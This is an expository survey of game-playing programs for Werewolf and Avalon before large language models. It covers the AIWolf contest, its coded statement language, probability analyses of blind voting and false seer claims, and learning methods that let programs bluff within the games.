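# AI agents for hidden-role games before large language models

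## The rules of hidden-role games and what counts as deception in them

In a hidden-role game, every player secretly belongs to one of two teams, and only one team, usually the smaller, knows who is on which. The best-known example is Mafia, also called Werewolf. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) traces it to Dimitry Davidoff in 1986. In Werewolf, a few werewolves hide among a larger group of villagers, who try to find them and vote them out. The Resistance and its variant Avalon have the same conflict, but with spies inside a resistance movement. The werewolves and the spies are the informed minority, and they have to stay hidden to win.

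Between 2014 and 2022, researchers built programs to play hidden-role games but had not yet used large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to do so. The programs communicated in a fixed code, sent bare signals or did not communicate at all. They still had to mislead their opponents and detect when opponents misled them.

In the general definition from *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), two teams have exactly opposite interests, members of a team win or lose together, and one team knows who is on each team. The paper identifies communication as the main difficulty, because members of the majority want to share what they know with teammates and keep it from opponents, but cannot tell the two apart.

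### Werewolf

Werewolf alternates between day and night. By day the players talk and then vote, and whoever gets the most votes leaves the game. By night the werewolves choose a human to kill. The humans win when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win when the humans no longer outnumber them.

Many of the early programs came out of AIWolf, a Japanese contest for software that plays Werewolf. The contest rules that AIWolf (2023) published have two sizes of village:

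| Role | Wins with | Special ability | 5 players | 15 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | Village | None | 2 | 8 |
| Seer | Village | Each night, learns whether one player is human or werewolf | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | Village | Learns whether the player voted out was a werewolf | 0 | 1 |
| Bodyguard | Village | Each night, protects one player from attack | 0 | 1 |
| Werewolf | Werewolves | Takes part in the night kill | 1 | 3 |
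| Possessed | Werewolves | None | 1 | 1 |

In *Development of Real-World Agent System for Werewolf Game*, Wang, Osawa and colleagues (2018) had one person sit in a circle with four robots and play the five-player version. They describe the possessed as a kind of spy: a human who wins if the werewolf wins but who looks like a villager when the seer checks. The possessed does not know who the werewolves are, and they do not know who the possessed is, yet they have to help each other.

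In each turn of talk, every program may broadcast one message, in random order. Each program may send up to ten messages a day, all chosen from a fixed list of coded statements. If a vote is tied, the programs vote once more without further talk, and after a second tie the server picks one of the tied players at random. On the first day nobody speaks in public, votes or dies, but in the 15-player game the three werewolves can already use a private channel, the "whisper", to plan false role claims. A role claim, which AIWolf calls "coming out", is a public statement, true or false, that one holds a certain role.

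The contest server never reveals a dead player's role. In the five-player game, the survivors can tell when they have voted out someone other than the werewolf, because the game would have ended if they had voted out the only one. If that player claimed to be the seer, however, they do not learn whether the claim was true. In the 15-player game, if play continues after a vote, only the medium learns for certain whether the player voted out was a werewolf, and the medium must then convince the others.

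### Five-player Avalon

Avalon has no night and nobody dies. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, set out the five-player rules as their program DeepRole played them. Three players belong to the resistance and two are spies, and the spies know each other. The game lasts up to five rounds, each of which runs as follows:

1. One player proposes a team of two or three, depending on the round, to go on a mission.
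2. All five players vote on the proposal, simultaneously and in the open. If it finds no majority, another player makes a proposal. Five rejections in one round hand the game to the spies.
3. Each member of an approved team secretly plays a card. Resistance players must play "success". Spies may play "success" or "fail", and a single "fail" sinks the mission.
4. Everyone sees how many "fail" cards came up, but not who played them.

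The spies win if three missions fail. If three missions succeed, one spy, the Assassin, guesses which resistance player is Merlin, who has known from the start who the spies are. The spies win if the guess is right, and the resistance wins if it is wrong. There are three candidates, so an Assassin with no clues has a one-in-three chance.

The majority therefore has something to conceal too. Merlin may speak of the spies "only in riddles", according to the University of Idaho Library's catalogue entry for the game, *The Resistance. Avalon*. If he votes against every team that contains a spy, he is easy to pick out at the end. To stay hidden, he may have to approve a team he knows is bad, which may lead his teammates, who also read his votes, to trust the wrong people. Werewolf has a milder version of this problem, because a seer who reveals their role early helps the village but also shows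 the werewolves whom to kill next.

### What players know, and what their words are worth

An information set consists of all the game situations that a player cannot tell apart from what they have seen. At the start of five-player Avalon, an ordinary resistance player knows only their own role, which leaves 24 ways to assign the remaining roles to the other four players. A spy faces three possibilities, one for each player who might be Merlin. Merlin faces two, since he knows who both spies are but not which of them is the Assassin. The number of information sets grows quickly once play begins, and Serrino and colleagues put the total for the whole game at 10^56 or more.

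Votes and mission results rule out some possibilities, or at least make them less likely. Talk can do the same, but it is weaker evidence. Dized's *The Resistance*, an online guide to the Avalon rules, allows players to name their card or lie about it but forbids them to show it. Such statements are cheap talk, meaning they carry no penalty, bind nobody and cannot be checked when they are made.

Cheap talk can still carry information. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain when, using a company that must place a worker called Sally in either a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, her claim to be able is worthless, because she would make it even if it were false. Farrell and Rabin add that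 ignoring talk altogether is always consistent with rational play, because a speaker nobody listens to may as well talk at random, and nobody has a reason to listen to random talk. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) notes that this uninformative outcome is the only equilibrium in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

A villager in Werewolf doesn't know whether a speaker shares their interests completely, as the seer does, or opposes them completely, as a werewolf does. The claim "I am the seer" is therefore informative only to the extent that a werewolf would find it risky to make, and much of the play in these games consists of making it risky.

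### Deception and its three channels

In comparisons of game-playing programs, deception means behaviour that gives other players a false belief to the deceiver's advantage, with or without conscious intent.

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, however the audience interprets it, and deception as a statement or action that induces incorrect beliefs. Either can occur without the other. A spy who plays "success" on the first mission to look loyal deceives the other players without saying anything, and a werewolf who claims to be the seer but convinces nobody lies without deceiving anyone. Sobel calls a deception a "bluff" only if it benefits the deceiver, so of the three terms, "bluff" is the closest to what these programs do. But Sobel assumes that the speaker has some model of how the audience will interpret a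 message, while a program can give its opponents a useful false belief just by following a rule its programmer wrote.

Roughly, Sobel counts a message as deceptive if another available message would have left the listener closer to the truth. By this test, even players who understand each other's strategies perfectly can be deceived, so deception does not require gullible victims. Villagers, for example, know that one of the people behaving like a villager is a werewolf, but they cannot tell which one.

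Players can deceive through actions, statements chosen from a fixed list, or free language. The early programs differed mainly in how many of these they could use.

Actions are the simplest of the three channels for deception. A spy may let a mission succeed, or a werewolf may vote against a fellow werewolf who will be eliminated anyway. Unlike cheap talk, these actions change the game. A spy who plays "success", for example, gives the resistance one of the three successful missions it needs. DeepRole could deceive only through actions because Serrino and colleagues left natural-language talk out of their version of Avalon.

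In games with a fixed list of statements, such as AIWolf, players can also make false role claims and report invented findings. Each coded statement has one accepted meaning, as Sobel's definition of a lie requires. A researcher who has the game log and the true roles can therefore identify many of the lies mechanically, such as a false claim to be the seer, without having to interpret tone.

People at the table use free language. According to University of Western Ontario's *The Resistance*, a basic rule of the tabletop game is that players may say anything at any time. They can be vague, change the subject, argue from true premises to a convenient conclusion, or say something accurate that they expect others to misread. Players limited to a list of coded statements could do little of this. Free language also gives a suspicious listener far more to work with, so it is not obvious in advance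 which side gains from it.

### What a village achieves by blind voting

A program's win rate means little without some idea of what luck alone would achieve. Take five players with one werewolf, begin with a day, and let the village vote blindly, so that every living player is equally likely to go. The first vote catches the werewolf with probability 1/5. If it misses, four players remain, the werewolf kills one overnight, and the last three vote again with a 1/3 chance of success. After a second miss one human faces one werewolf and the game is lost. The village therefore wins

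1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3) = 7/15

of its games, or about 47%. The seer and the possessed make no difference to this figure as long as everybody votes at random.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives a formula for a lone mafioso among any number of players, and for five it yields the complementary 8/15. For larger mafias the same paper has a recurrence. Write w(n, m) for the chance that m mafiosi among n players win. A day and a night remove two players, and the vote hits a mafioso with probability m/n, so

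w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1).

By the same calculation, a blind village wins about 25% of games with three werewolves among 15 players, if every night attack succeeds. A village that wins 40% of its games is therefore doing worse than chance in the five-player version of AIWolf, but much better than chance in the 15-player version.

In a game without a seer, blind voting is the best that a village of perfect players can do. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved this in *Mafia*. As long as the villagers hold a majority, they can force a random choice by having everyone announce a number at the same moment, using the sum to pick a player, and all voting for that player. The villagers cannot do better, because the werewolves can follow any cleverer scheme they adopt and act like villagers throughout. When a village does better than blind voting, the reason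 may be the seer's findings or mistakes by the werewolves.

### How large a mafia makes an even game

Braverman and colleagues found that when nobody has special knowledge, only on the order of √R mafiosi are needed in a town of R players to give the two sides comparable chances. In their simulations, the break-even point was close to 0.643 × √R, or about 64 mafiosi in a town of 10,000.

The square root arises because the mafia shrinks more slowly than the total number of players. Each round removes two players, but only the daytime vote can eliminate a mafioso. When a hundredth of the players remain, on average a tenth of the mafia is left. If 64 of 10,000 players start as mafiosi, about six remain among the last 100 and one or so among the last four, and the final votes decide the game. If 640 start as mafiosi, they reach a majority while well over 100 players remain.

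Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, objected that the theorem as stated does not establish this conclusion. The objection seems weaker than Yao suggests, because the counterexample uses bounds that change with the size of the town, which the original theorem does not allow. The paper still supports the square-root rule with a separate argument, which shows that the mafia's chance of winning lies between two explicit multiples of M/√R, where M is the number of mafiosi.

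Without a detective, about 640 mafiosi would make an even game in a town of a million. Braverman and colleagues showed that if the town has even one detective, the equivalent of AIWolf's seer, the mafia needs a fixed share of the population to have a comparable chance. A mafia that grows only as the square root of the population then almost always loses once the town is large enough.

The town needs the detective to produce a list of people who are certainly innocent. Exposing mafiosi is not enough, because a detective survives for about R/4 rounds at best, long enough to check about half the mafia, and the other half would still be far above the square-root threshold. In the strategy that Braverman and colleagues analyse, the detective checks players at random and keeps quiet for a long stretch, while everyone else votes blindly. The detective then sends the list of confirmed citizens, in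 encrypted form, to the people on it, and asks the town to vote the detective out. The death reveals the detective's role and so proves that the list is genuine. From then on, the confirmed citizens are a second informed group, able to coordinate as the mafia could from the beginning. Each day they secretly agree on a target who is not on the list and vote as a block.

This relies on secret messages among villagers and a public reveal of each player's role at death, neither of which the AIWolf programs had. Braverman and colleagues also give a version without encryption, in which the detective waits until the confirmed citizens are more than half of the survivors and then publishes the list. It works with some positive probability against a small enough mafia, but the guarantee is much weaker, since even a mafia of order √R has a real chance of killing the detective first. The detective must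 also still die and have their role revealed before the others will believe the list. In AIWolf, the server keeps the roles of the dead secret, so a seer's claim stays unverified even after the seer dies.

Brand calculated the exact value of a detective in small games with a single mafioso, again allowing encrypted messages. With five players, adding a detective lowers the mafioso's chance of winning from 8/15 to 1/6. The detective anonymously supplies a shuffled list of the other four players, encrypted so that the town can open only one name at a time, and the town votes from the top of it. To win, the mafioso must survive the first vote (3/4), happen to kill the detective that night (1/3), and survive the last vote among three players (2/3). If the mafioso kills anyone else, the detective's next check will identify the mafioso.

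Posing as the detective does not save the mafioso in this game, because the town has two votes and uses them to remove both claimants. Brand points out that the proof fails with two mafiosi, because one can pose as the detective while the other passes for a villager. AIWolf's five-player village has only one werewolf, but it also has the possessed, who can make the false claim while the werewolf keeps quiet. If the village votes out both self-declared seers, it uses its two votes on the real seer and the possessed, and the werewolf wins.

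## The AIWolf contest and its coded language, 2014 to 2016

According to *Japanese chatbots impersonate werewolves* (Fong, 2017), a group of Japanese AI researchers launched the AIWolf project in 2013. They hoped a public contest would produce programs that could take a person's place in a game of Werewolf. *AI Wolf Contest* (Toriumi, Osawa and colleagues, 2017) compares this approach to RoboCup, the robot football tournament, where each year's entrants learn from the previous year's. The six organisers who wrote it worked at six universities, from Tokyo to Hakodate.

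### Why Werewolf

The group was looking for a standard problem, a shared task on which many researchers can compare their methods. Chess had long been the main one, and Matsubara (2020), one of the organisers, recalls in *analysis of players' thinking process of werewolf game* that researchers called it the fruit fly of AI, after the insect widely used in genetics research. In Matsubara's view, a game has served its purpose once programs can beat the best human players. Chess reached that point in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had effectively reached it by 2015. In a grant plan from that year, Matsubara estimated that Go would take about ten more years, but a program beat a top professional in 2016. Toriumi, Inaba and colleagues (2016), in *Development of Game AI by using Collective Intelligence*, proposed Werewolf as the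 next standard problem after chess, shogi and Go.

In chess, shogi and Go, both players see the whole board. Poker players hide their cards but know who their opponents are. Most Werewolf players don't know who their opponents are and have to find out mainly by talking. *AI Wolf Contest* adds that no stable strategy exists, because a werewolf will copy any behaviour that makes a player look like a loyal villager. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, since Braverman and colleagues had already proved that blind voting is optimal for a village without a seer.

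The organisers also had goals that chess programmers did not need to consider. In *Development of AI Wolf Server*, Toriumi, Kajiwara and colleagues (2014) wanted programs that could reason in several layers about how they appear to others. They also wanted programs that played against people to let themselves be fooled now and then, so that the game stayed fun.

### When the contest began

Sources differ on when the series began. *AIWolfDial 2023* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include several of the founders, counts annual competitions from 2014. *AI Wolf Contest* describes the event of 27 August 2015 as the first contest. It took place at CEDEC, one of Japan's largest conferences for video-game developers.

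The earlier date probably refers to smaller events. Fong reports that the group had run "mini games" since 2014 at a tournament at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, in addition to the large summer contest at CEDEC. Fong also calls the 2017 contest the third. In their 2014 paper, Toriumi, Kajiwara and colleagues announced that the server was available, planned a tutorial for that November and were still recruiting entrants for a contest in about March 2015. The first large contest, and the first with published results, was therefore held in August 2015.

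### The server and the programs

A central server acts as the game master. It deals the roles, counts the votes, carries out the night actions and keeps a log. Each player is a separate program that connects to the server over a network, or runs on the same machine when developers want to simulate many games quickly.

The server sends a request and the program answers it. Toriumi and colleagues list 11 requests. Three signal the start of a game, the start of a day and the end of the game. Two are for the program's name and preferred role. Two are for speech, one in public and the other in the werewolves' private channel. The other four are for the choice of a player to vote out, check as seer, protect as bodyguard or attack as werewolf.

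With each request, the server sends the facts that the player receiving it is allowed to know. In a sample message from the 2014 paper, player 0 has to speak on the first day of discussion. Player 0 learns that it and player 5 are the werewolves, that the village voted out player 6, and that player 1 died in the night. It also sees that player 3 has just correctly accused it of being a werewolf. A villager in the same game would also see the accusation and the deaths, but not the werewolves' identities or private messages.

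The organisers supplied entrants with default behaviour for every role, so a team could write its own seer and leave the other roles as they were. They also published the finalists' source code and expected the next year's entrants to study it and beat it.

### The ten statements

Conversation in ordinary Japanese was too hard for programs at the time, so the organisers wrote a small artificial language. They based it on Werewolf BBS, a Japanese website where people play the game by posting messages. The site allows a villager only 20 messages a day and a werewolf 30, and its players had developed a shorthand to save space. "CO", for "coming out", was their abbreviation for a role claim. According to *AI Wolf Contest*, ten types of statement were enough to express half of the utterances in the site's logs:

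| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| estimate(player, role) | I suspect that this player has this role |
| comingout(player, role) | I declare that this player, usually myself, has this role |
| divined(player, human/werewolf) | As seer, I checked this player and this was the result |
| inquested(player, human/werewolf) | As medium, I learned this about the player we voted out |
| guarded(player) | As bodyguard, I protected this player |
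| vote(player) | I am going to vote for this player |
| agree(day, number) | I agree with that numbered statement |
| disagree(day, number) | I disagree with that numbered statement |
| skip() | I have nothing to say this turn but want to go on listening |
| over() | I have nothing more to say today |

A program needs both "skip" and "over" because the server has to detect when a discussion has finished. Under AIWolf's 2023 rules, the day's talk ends when every player has sent "over", when everyone has skipped three times in a row, or after 20 turns.

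Lying in this language is easy because the server rejects statements that break the grammar but does not check whether they are true. A werewolf can pose as the seer by sending "comingout" with its own number and the role of seer, then "divined" with a villager's number and the word "werewolf". The real seer would send messages of the same form.

The other players can only compare each statement with the rest of the record and with what they privately know. Toriumi and colleagues give a simple example in which two players claim to be the seer and one of them reports that you are a werewolf. If you are human, you know that this player is lying and belongs to the werewolves' side, but everybody else sees only an accusation and a denial. The organisers left each entrant to decide which role to fake, when to fake it and whom to believe.

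### What the code left out

A falsely accused villager can send "disagree" and can call the accuser a werewolf, but cannot explain why. Toriumi and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2014, when the language was even smaller. Players could then claim a role, report what they had learned and name a suspect, but could not explain a complicated inference. Other agents could reconstruct the reasoning only if their programmers had anticipated it.

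The ten statements of the first contest were a deliberate simplification of a richer language the group had already designed. Kajiwara, Toriumi and colleagues (2014) describe that language in *Abstraction of Optimal Strategy in “Are you a Werewolf?” by Reinforcement Learning*. A speaker could state a degree of confidence, join two claims with "because" and make a "request", none of which was possible in the contest. To report a werewolf, the seer would declare with 100% confidence both that it had inspected player A yesterday and that A was a wolf. But Kajiwara and colleagues used only role claims, seers' results and mediums' results in their own simulations.

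Players also could not ask questions or make appeals, such as pleading for one more day, offering to vote with someone in return for support, or asking a quiet player for an opinion. The organisers had chosen Werewolf partly because it requires persuasion, but in the 2015 contest a program could persuade others only by building a credible record of claims and votes.

The coded language also left out small talk and body language, which both seem to matter when people play. *You Will Be Executed If You Keep Chatting* labelled players' utterances on Werewolf BBS to study how a player's habits of speech affect whom the others attack and execute. In *Realizing atmosphere of discussion of werewolf by AI werewolf*, Katagami, Kobayashi and colleagues (2015) had people play through lifelike on-screen characters and try to pick out the AI werewolves among them, and concluded that non-verbal information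 was important. A program limited to the ten statements can't give itself away by chatting too much or looking nervous, so lying is somewhat less risky than usual, but it also can't win anyone over by being likeable.

It is hard to say how much of the game the coded language could express. The organisers' figure of one half is a share of all utterances, regardless of their importance. The other half may have been mostly greetings and jokes, or it may have included the arguments that decided games. The figure also comes from a website where people already wrote in shorthand, so the share would probably be lower in face-to-face games.

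Version 3.6 later added seven operators to the language, including "because", and by 2023 the rules allowed 23 kinds of message. Programmers were slow to use the new options, though. Amano, Yoshida and colleagues point out in *A consideration of effect on request communication in AIWolf* that most earlier AIWolf programs had no strategy for using the request command. In their experiments, requests contributed to the win rate under some conditions. Teams probably neglected requests because a request achieves nothing unless other teams' programs respond to it, so no single team had much to gain by going first. The organisers also added a natural language division, where programs speak Japanese or English, and the coded contest became the protocol division.

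### The 2015 contest

78 teams joined the first contest, and 45 of them submitted a program. The organisers rejected seven programs because of errors, which left 38 for the preliminary round. Each game had 15 players, and the same 15 programs played together in sets of 100 games with changing roles. In each game, every program on the winning side scored one point. The best 15 programs went on to the final, which consisted of 1,124,890 games.

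More than half of the entrants came from universities and other educational institutions. Students made up a smaller share of the finalists than of the entrants, which the organisers took as a sign that professional programmers wrote better agents. Several media outlets covered the event, and the idea of "lying AIs" prompted some public discussion.

In the preliminary round the best program won 49.2% of its games and the worst 36.3%. It may look odd that every program lost more often than it won, but the teams are of unequal size. Assume the roles were the same as in the later 15-player rules, with 11 players on the village's side and four on the werewolves'. If the village wins a share v of the games, the average program wins

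(11v + 4(1 − v))/15 = (4 + 7v)/15

of them. This is below one half whenever the village wins less than half the time. An average of 43%, near the middle of the reported range, would mean that the village won about 35% of games. Under blind voting it would win about 25%. The villages of 2015 were therefore probably doing better than chance, though the seer's findings and the bodyguard's protection may account for much of the difference.

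Most of the 38 programs had similar win rates. The organisers found no significant difference between the programs in 15th and 16th place, and admitted that luck had decided which of them reached the final. The differences were clearer in the final, where the top five programs were significantly stronger than the other ten, and the winner, UDON, was significantly stronger than all the rest.

The organisers also broke the results down by role. Finalists did better than non-finalists in every role, and their lead was clearest as seer and werewolf, between four and five percentage points. As the medium, the best and worst programs had almost the same results. As the possessed, some high-ranking programs did worse than low-ranking ones. The organisers suspected that this role calls for different skills from the others, which is plausible because the possessed has to help werewolves it cannot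 identify.

### Why a win rate says little about lying

It is tempting to read the finalists' lead as werewolves as a measure of how well they lied. The scoring does not support that.

The overall ranking mainly reflects how well a program plays for the village, rather than how well it conceals its role. With the later role mix, a program plays a werewolf in three games out of 15, so winning five percentage points more often in that role raises its overall win rate by one point. The same improvement as the seer, a role it plays in one game out of 15, adds a third of a point.

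The win rate in the werewolf role alone is more informative, but it still measures the team's result. A werewolf that makes a clumsy false claim and is voted out on the first day gets the same point as its partners if they go on to win. Another werewolf may convince everybody and still lose because the village found the other two. A werewolf also chooses whom to kill and how to vote, and a program could do both well without ever making a false claim.

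The results also depend on the programs being lied to. A lie in the 2015 contest only had to fool the other programs entered, some of which were not very good. The organisers noted that a few behaved strangely even in the final. If the village programs believe the first player to claim the role of seer, any werewolf that claims it early will appear to be skilled at lying.

A program can also benefit from familiarity with its opponents. Under the 2023 rules, it keeps its memory for all 100 games of a set, faces the same opponents throughout and learns everyone's true role after each game. It can therefore discover that a particular opponent claims to be the seer only when playing a werewolf. This skill is closer to learning one opponent's habits than to detecting lies in general.

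Over 100 games, chance typically shifts a win rate by about five percentage points, which is more than the finalists' lead in most roles. Over 1.1 million games, the typical error falls to about a twentieth of a point. The organisers needed a very long final to separate the programs, but with that many games even a tiny difference in strength is statistically significant, so "significantly" may describe a small lead.

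A more direct test is to find the false claims in the game logs and check whether the villagers then voted as the liar wanted.

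## How AIWolf programs lied and judged claims, 2014 to 2021

The standard lie in AIWolf is a false claim to be the seer, backed by invented results that can accuse an innocent player or clear a partner. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (Shibata, Miki and Nakamura, 2023) explains that either the werewolf or the possessed may tell this lie to confuse the village. The lie hurts the village even if nobody fully believes it, because the real seer becomes one of two claimants whom nobody can check.

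### Two seers, from a villager's seat

Suppose agent 1 is an ordinary villager in the five-player game. The other four players are the seer, the werewolf, the possessed and the second villager, in one of 24 arrangements. Agents 2 and 3 both claim to be the seer. If the real seer always claims the role and villagers never do, one of the two is the seer and the other is the werewolf or the possessed. This leaves eight arrangements, because there are two choices for the real seer, two for the liar's role, and two ways to assign the remaining roles to agents 4 and 5.

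Agent 2 then reports that agent 4 is a werewolf, while agent 3 reports that agent 4 is human. The real seer's report must be true, and the possessed looks human to the seer, so only four arrangements fit:

| Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer | Possessed | Werewolf | Villager |
| Werewolf | Seer | Possessed | Villager |
| Werewolf | Seer | Villager | Possessed |
| Possessed | Seer | Villager | Werewolf |

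If agent 1 gives all four equal weight, the probability of being the werewolf is 1/2 for agent 2 and 1/4 each for agents 4 and 5. Agent 3 can't be the werewolf, because if agent 3 is lying, the accusation against agent 4 is true.

Agent 1 should therefore vote for agent 2, who is the werewolf in two of the four arrangements and the possessed in a third. Voting out the possessed also helps the village a good deal, because if the village votes out one of its own on the first day instead, the werewolf and the possessed will usually be two of the last three players and can together outvote the third. In a sample game that Shibata and colleagues print, the possessed announces its role at this point and proposes a "power play" to the werewolf.

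Now suppose agent 1 also assumes that werewolves never claim to be the seer and leave that to the possessed. This rules out the two arrangements with agent 2 as the werewolf and leaves agents 4 and 5 equally suspect. If a werewolf knows the village reasons this way, its safest move is to claim to be the seer.

The equal weights also depend on the assumption that liars accuse people as often as they clear them. Given the same statements from the players, agent 3 would certainly be the real seer if liars always accused, but agent 2 would be the real seer and agent 4 the werewolf if liars never did.

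A short formula shows how much depends on these habits. Let the werewolf claim to be the seer with probability q and the possessed with probability p, independently of each other. The chance that agent 2 is the werewolf is then

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

The probability is 1/2 when q = p, as before. It is about 6% if the possessed claims 80% of the time and the werewolf 20%.

*Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies* (2024) points out that an accused villager knows the accuser is lying and so, unlike agent 1, can conclude that the rival claimant is the real seer. The villager still can't tell whether the accuser is the werewolf or the possessed.

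In larger villages the real seer may also stay silent. Kajiwara, Toriumi and Inaba allowed for this in *Design of Agent in "Are you a Werewolf?" using Reinforcement Learning*, which uses a game with 11 players. They list nine possible combinations of roles for two players who both claim to be the seer and a third player they disagree about. In five of the nine, both claimants are lying.

### Estimating the habits of werewolves

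A program has to get its assumptions about werewolves from somewhere, and at first programmers wrote them in by hand. Udon, which won the contests of 2015 and 2016, applied the reasoning above to 15 players. Kimura and Ito (2018), in *Improvement of Role Estimation using Machine Learning in werewolf AI*, describe how it worked:

1. Udon lists every possible set of three werewolves and one possessed, 5,460 in all, and strikes out the sets that the game's events rule out.
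2. It gives every player a werewolf score and a possessed score by multiplying together one number for each thing the player has done. Its programmers chose these numbers by judgement.
3. It multiplies the scores of the four players in each remaining set, then adjusts the result for how the players have treated each other, for example in their votes.

The alternative was to learn the numbers from game logs. In *Development of AI Wolf Agent using SVM to Detect Werewolves*, Kajiwara, Toriumi and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 10,000 examples from the 2015 contest. This algorithm learns from labelled examples how to separate two classes, here humans and werewolves. It used the day, the number of claimants for each role, what a player had claimed and reported, what seers had reported about that player, and how often the player had announced one vote and cast another. They compared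 it with the ten contest programs that announced their suspicions when playing as villagers. For any given share of werewolves caught, a higher proportion of its accusations were correct than of theirs.

Better detection raised the win rate only slightly. A villager program that merely voted for any "seer" who had accused it won 39.2% of 10,000 games against leading entrants. It won 41.0% when the support vector machine chose its votes, and 41.8% when the program also announced those votes. Kajiwara and colleagues report both gains as significant, but with 10,000 games each, the second is small enough to be luck. They point out that one villager among 15 players can't change much. Kimura and Ito objected that the comparison program was weak.

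Kimura and Ito therefore tried to improve Udon itself by replacing its hand-chosen numbers with support vector regression, a related method that produces a score instead of a yes or no. Udon identified werewolves correctly about 30% of the time on every day of the game. The new version did worse for the first three days, moved ahead on day 4, and was clearly better from day 5 to day 8. Kimura and Ito then used Udon's own scores up to day 3 and the learned scores afterwards, and the win rate rose from 53.2% to 55.2%.

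The test opponents were the same programs that had produced the training games, so some of this gain may come from familiarity with those programs. Kimura and Ito left tests against unfamiliar opponents for later work.

Other researchers moved on to neural networks. In *人狼知能エージェント同士の対戦における自プレイヤーの役職別の役職推定*, Ishikawa and Watanabe report that one such network estimated roles in the five-player game with 71.9% accuracy. They then added clues available only to particular roles, such as the seer. Takahashi and Otsuki later used no hand-picked clues in *Vote Prediction of AI Werewolf Using a Transformer*. They treated the coded game log as an artificial language and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, to predict votes from it.

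### Habits copied from people

In *Simulation of the Werewolf Game using Action Probability*, Hirata, Inaba and colleagues used 3,726 human games from Werewolf BBS to make programs behave like people. They wrote 477 text patterns to find messages in which players claimed a role or reported a result, then counted what people had done in each situation. If human werewolves in some situation had chosen one kind of victim 432 times out of 546, the program would choose that kind with probability 79.1%. The method covered eight decisions, including whether a werewolf makes a false claim, whom a false seer pretends to have checked, and whom to vote out.

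With 15 such programs playing, the village won 42% of 10,000 games and the werewolves won 58%. (The paper's abstract gives 56% for the werewolves, but its results list 5,765 werewolf wins.) The village won only 22% of games when the programs acted at random, while it had won 62% when people played on the website.

Copying human habits thus raised the village's win rate by about 20 percentage points, but left it about 20 points below the human rate. Some of this gap may be due to discussion, since the programs copied people's decisions without the arguments that led to them. Other possible causes are that the text patterns found only 88% of reported results and misread some of those, and that the programs ignored how many days were left. The simulated games also had a different mix of roles, but with no possessed, which should have made it easier for the village to win.

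### Learning when to lie

In Q-learning, a program keeps a value for each action in each situation, and after every game it adjusts the values according to who won. In their 2014 simulations, Kajiwara and colleagues used this method to let programs find out for themselves whom to target, which role to fake and when to report false results. They ran 100 million games under each condition. The village's win rates were:

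| | Werewolves' side does not learn | Werewolves' side learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Village does not learn** | 38.6% | 22.3% |
| **Village learns** | 52.9% | 36.4% |

Either side gained about 15 points if it alone learned. When both did, the village ended up close to where it had started.

The programs also learned which lies worked best. Werewolves did best when all of them posed as ordinary villagers, in which case the village won 20.9% of games. The village won 36.9% when werewolves posed as the seer and 59.2% when they posed as both seer and medium. The possessed did best by claiming to be the seer. The counts in the five-player example are consistent with these results. Under equal weights, a werewolf who claims and accuses is the prime suspect, with a probability of 1/2, while a werewolf who leaves the claim to the possessed has a probability of only 1/4.

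A false seer did best by reporting that a player whom another seer had already checked was a werewolf. If the village then voted out an innocent player, the medium could expose the lie. But false mediums were common, so the village had learned to vote out suspicious mediums. This often left it without a medium it could rely on, which made the false seer's lie safer.

The opposite trick is to accuse a real werewolf. *人狼ゲームにおける人狼の役職推定を用いた身内切りの検討* (Akamine, 2021) describes an experiment by Goto in which a werewolf posed as the seer and accused a fellow werewolf on the first day. The plan was for the village to vote out the partner and the medium to confirm the result, so that everyone would then trust the false seer. Against finalists from the 2017 contest, the werewolves' win rate fell by about 40%, so the added trust didn't make up for losing one of their three members.

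Both results depend on the opponents. In the 2014 simulations, all the programs shared what they had learned, so a strategy might work only against that style of play. Kajiwara, Toriumi and Inaba tried to fix this by training 55 learners in five separate groups and reshuffling them between rounds. Among untrained programs, a learner helped its side in every role. As a werewolf, for example, it cut the village's win rate from 36.2% to 27.4%. But it was no better than a learner trained the old way, which cut the rate to 26.6%. Kajiwara and colleagues suspected that varied training did little for a program that could not recognise which kind of opponent it faced.

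### Seeing oneself as others do, and choosing what to say

To lie well, an agent also needs to know how it looks to the other players, so Nakamura and colleagues gave their agent two linked models. One estimates everyone's role from the agent's own point of view, and the other estimates what each of the other players believes about the roles.

In the five-player example, agent 1 knows that it is a villager, but agent 5 doesn't. If agent 5 is the other villager and reasons the same way, it gives agent 1 a 1/4 chance of being the werewolf. An agent with the second model can calculate this and see that agent 2 is under more suspicion than it is. A werewolf agent with this model can use the same calculation to compare possible lies before telling one.

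Deep Q-networks replace the table of values in Q-learning with a neural network, which can estimate values for situations not seen in training. Wang and Kaneko (2018), in *Application of Deep Q Network in Werewolf Game Agents*, divided the game into two problems, exchanging information and choosing targets for votes and abilities, and addressed only the second. Their network had 393 neurons, the most in any Werewolf program up to then, and trained for 500,000 games. It chose targets without hand-written rules and won more often than the earlier Q-learning programs and some contest entrants.

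The network had no part in deciding what to claim, so its success is weak evidence about lying with words. Fukuda and Anada's *An Agent for Werewolf Game using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that estimates roles with one neural network, then uses a deep Q-network to choose the general direction of its reply based on what others have said to it.

### Two tactics borrowed from people

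Most of these programs were built on the assumption that only the werewolves' side lies. In *Research into a Werewolf Game AI*, Ito and Grimbergen (2017) studied 50 games between people and found villagers using tactics that the programs rarely used. They added two of these tactics to Udon.

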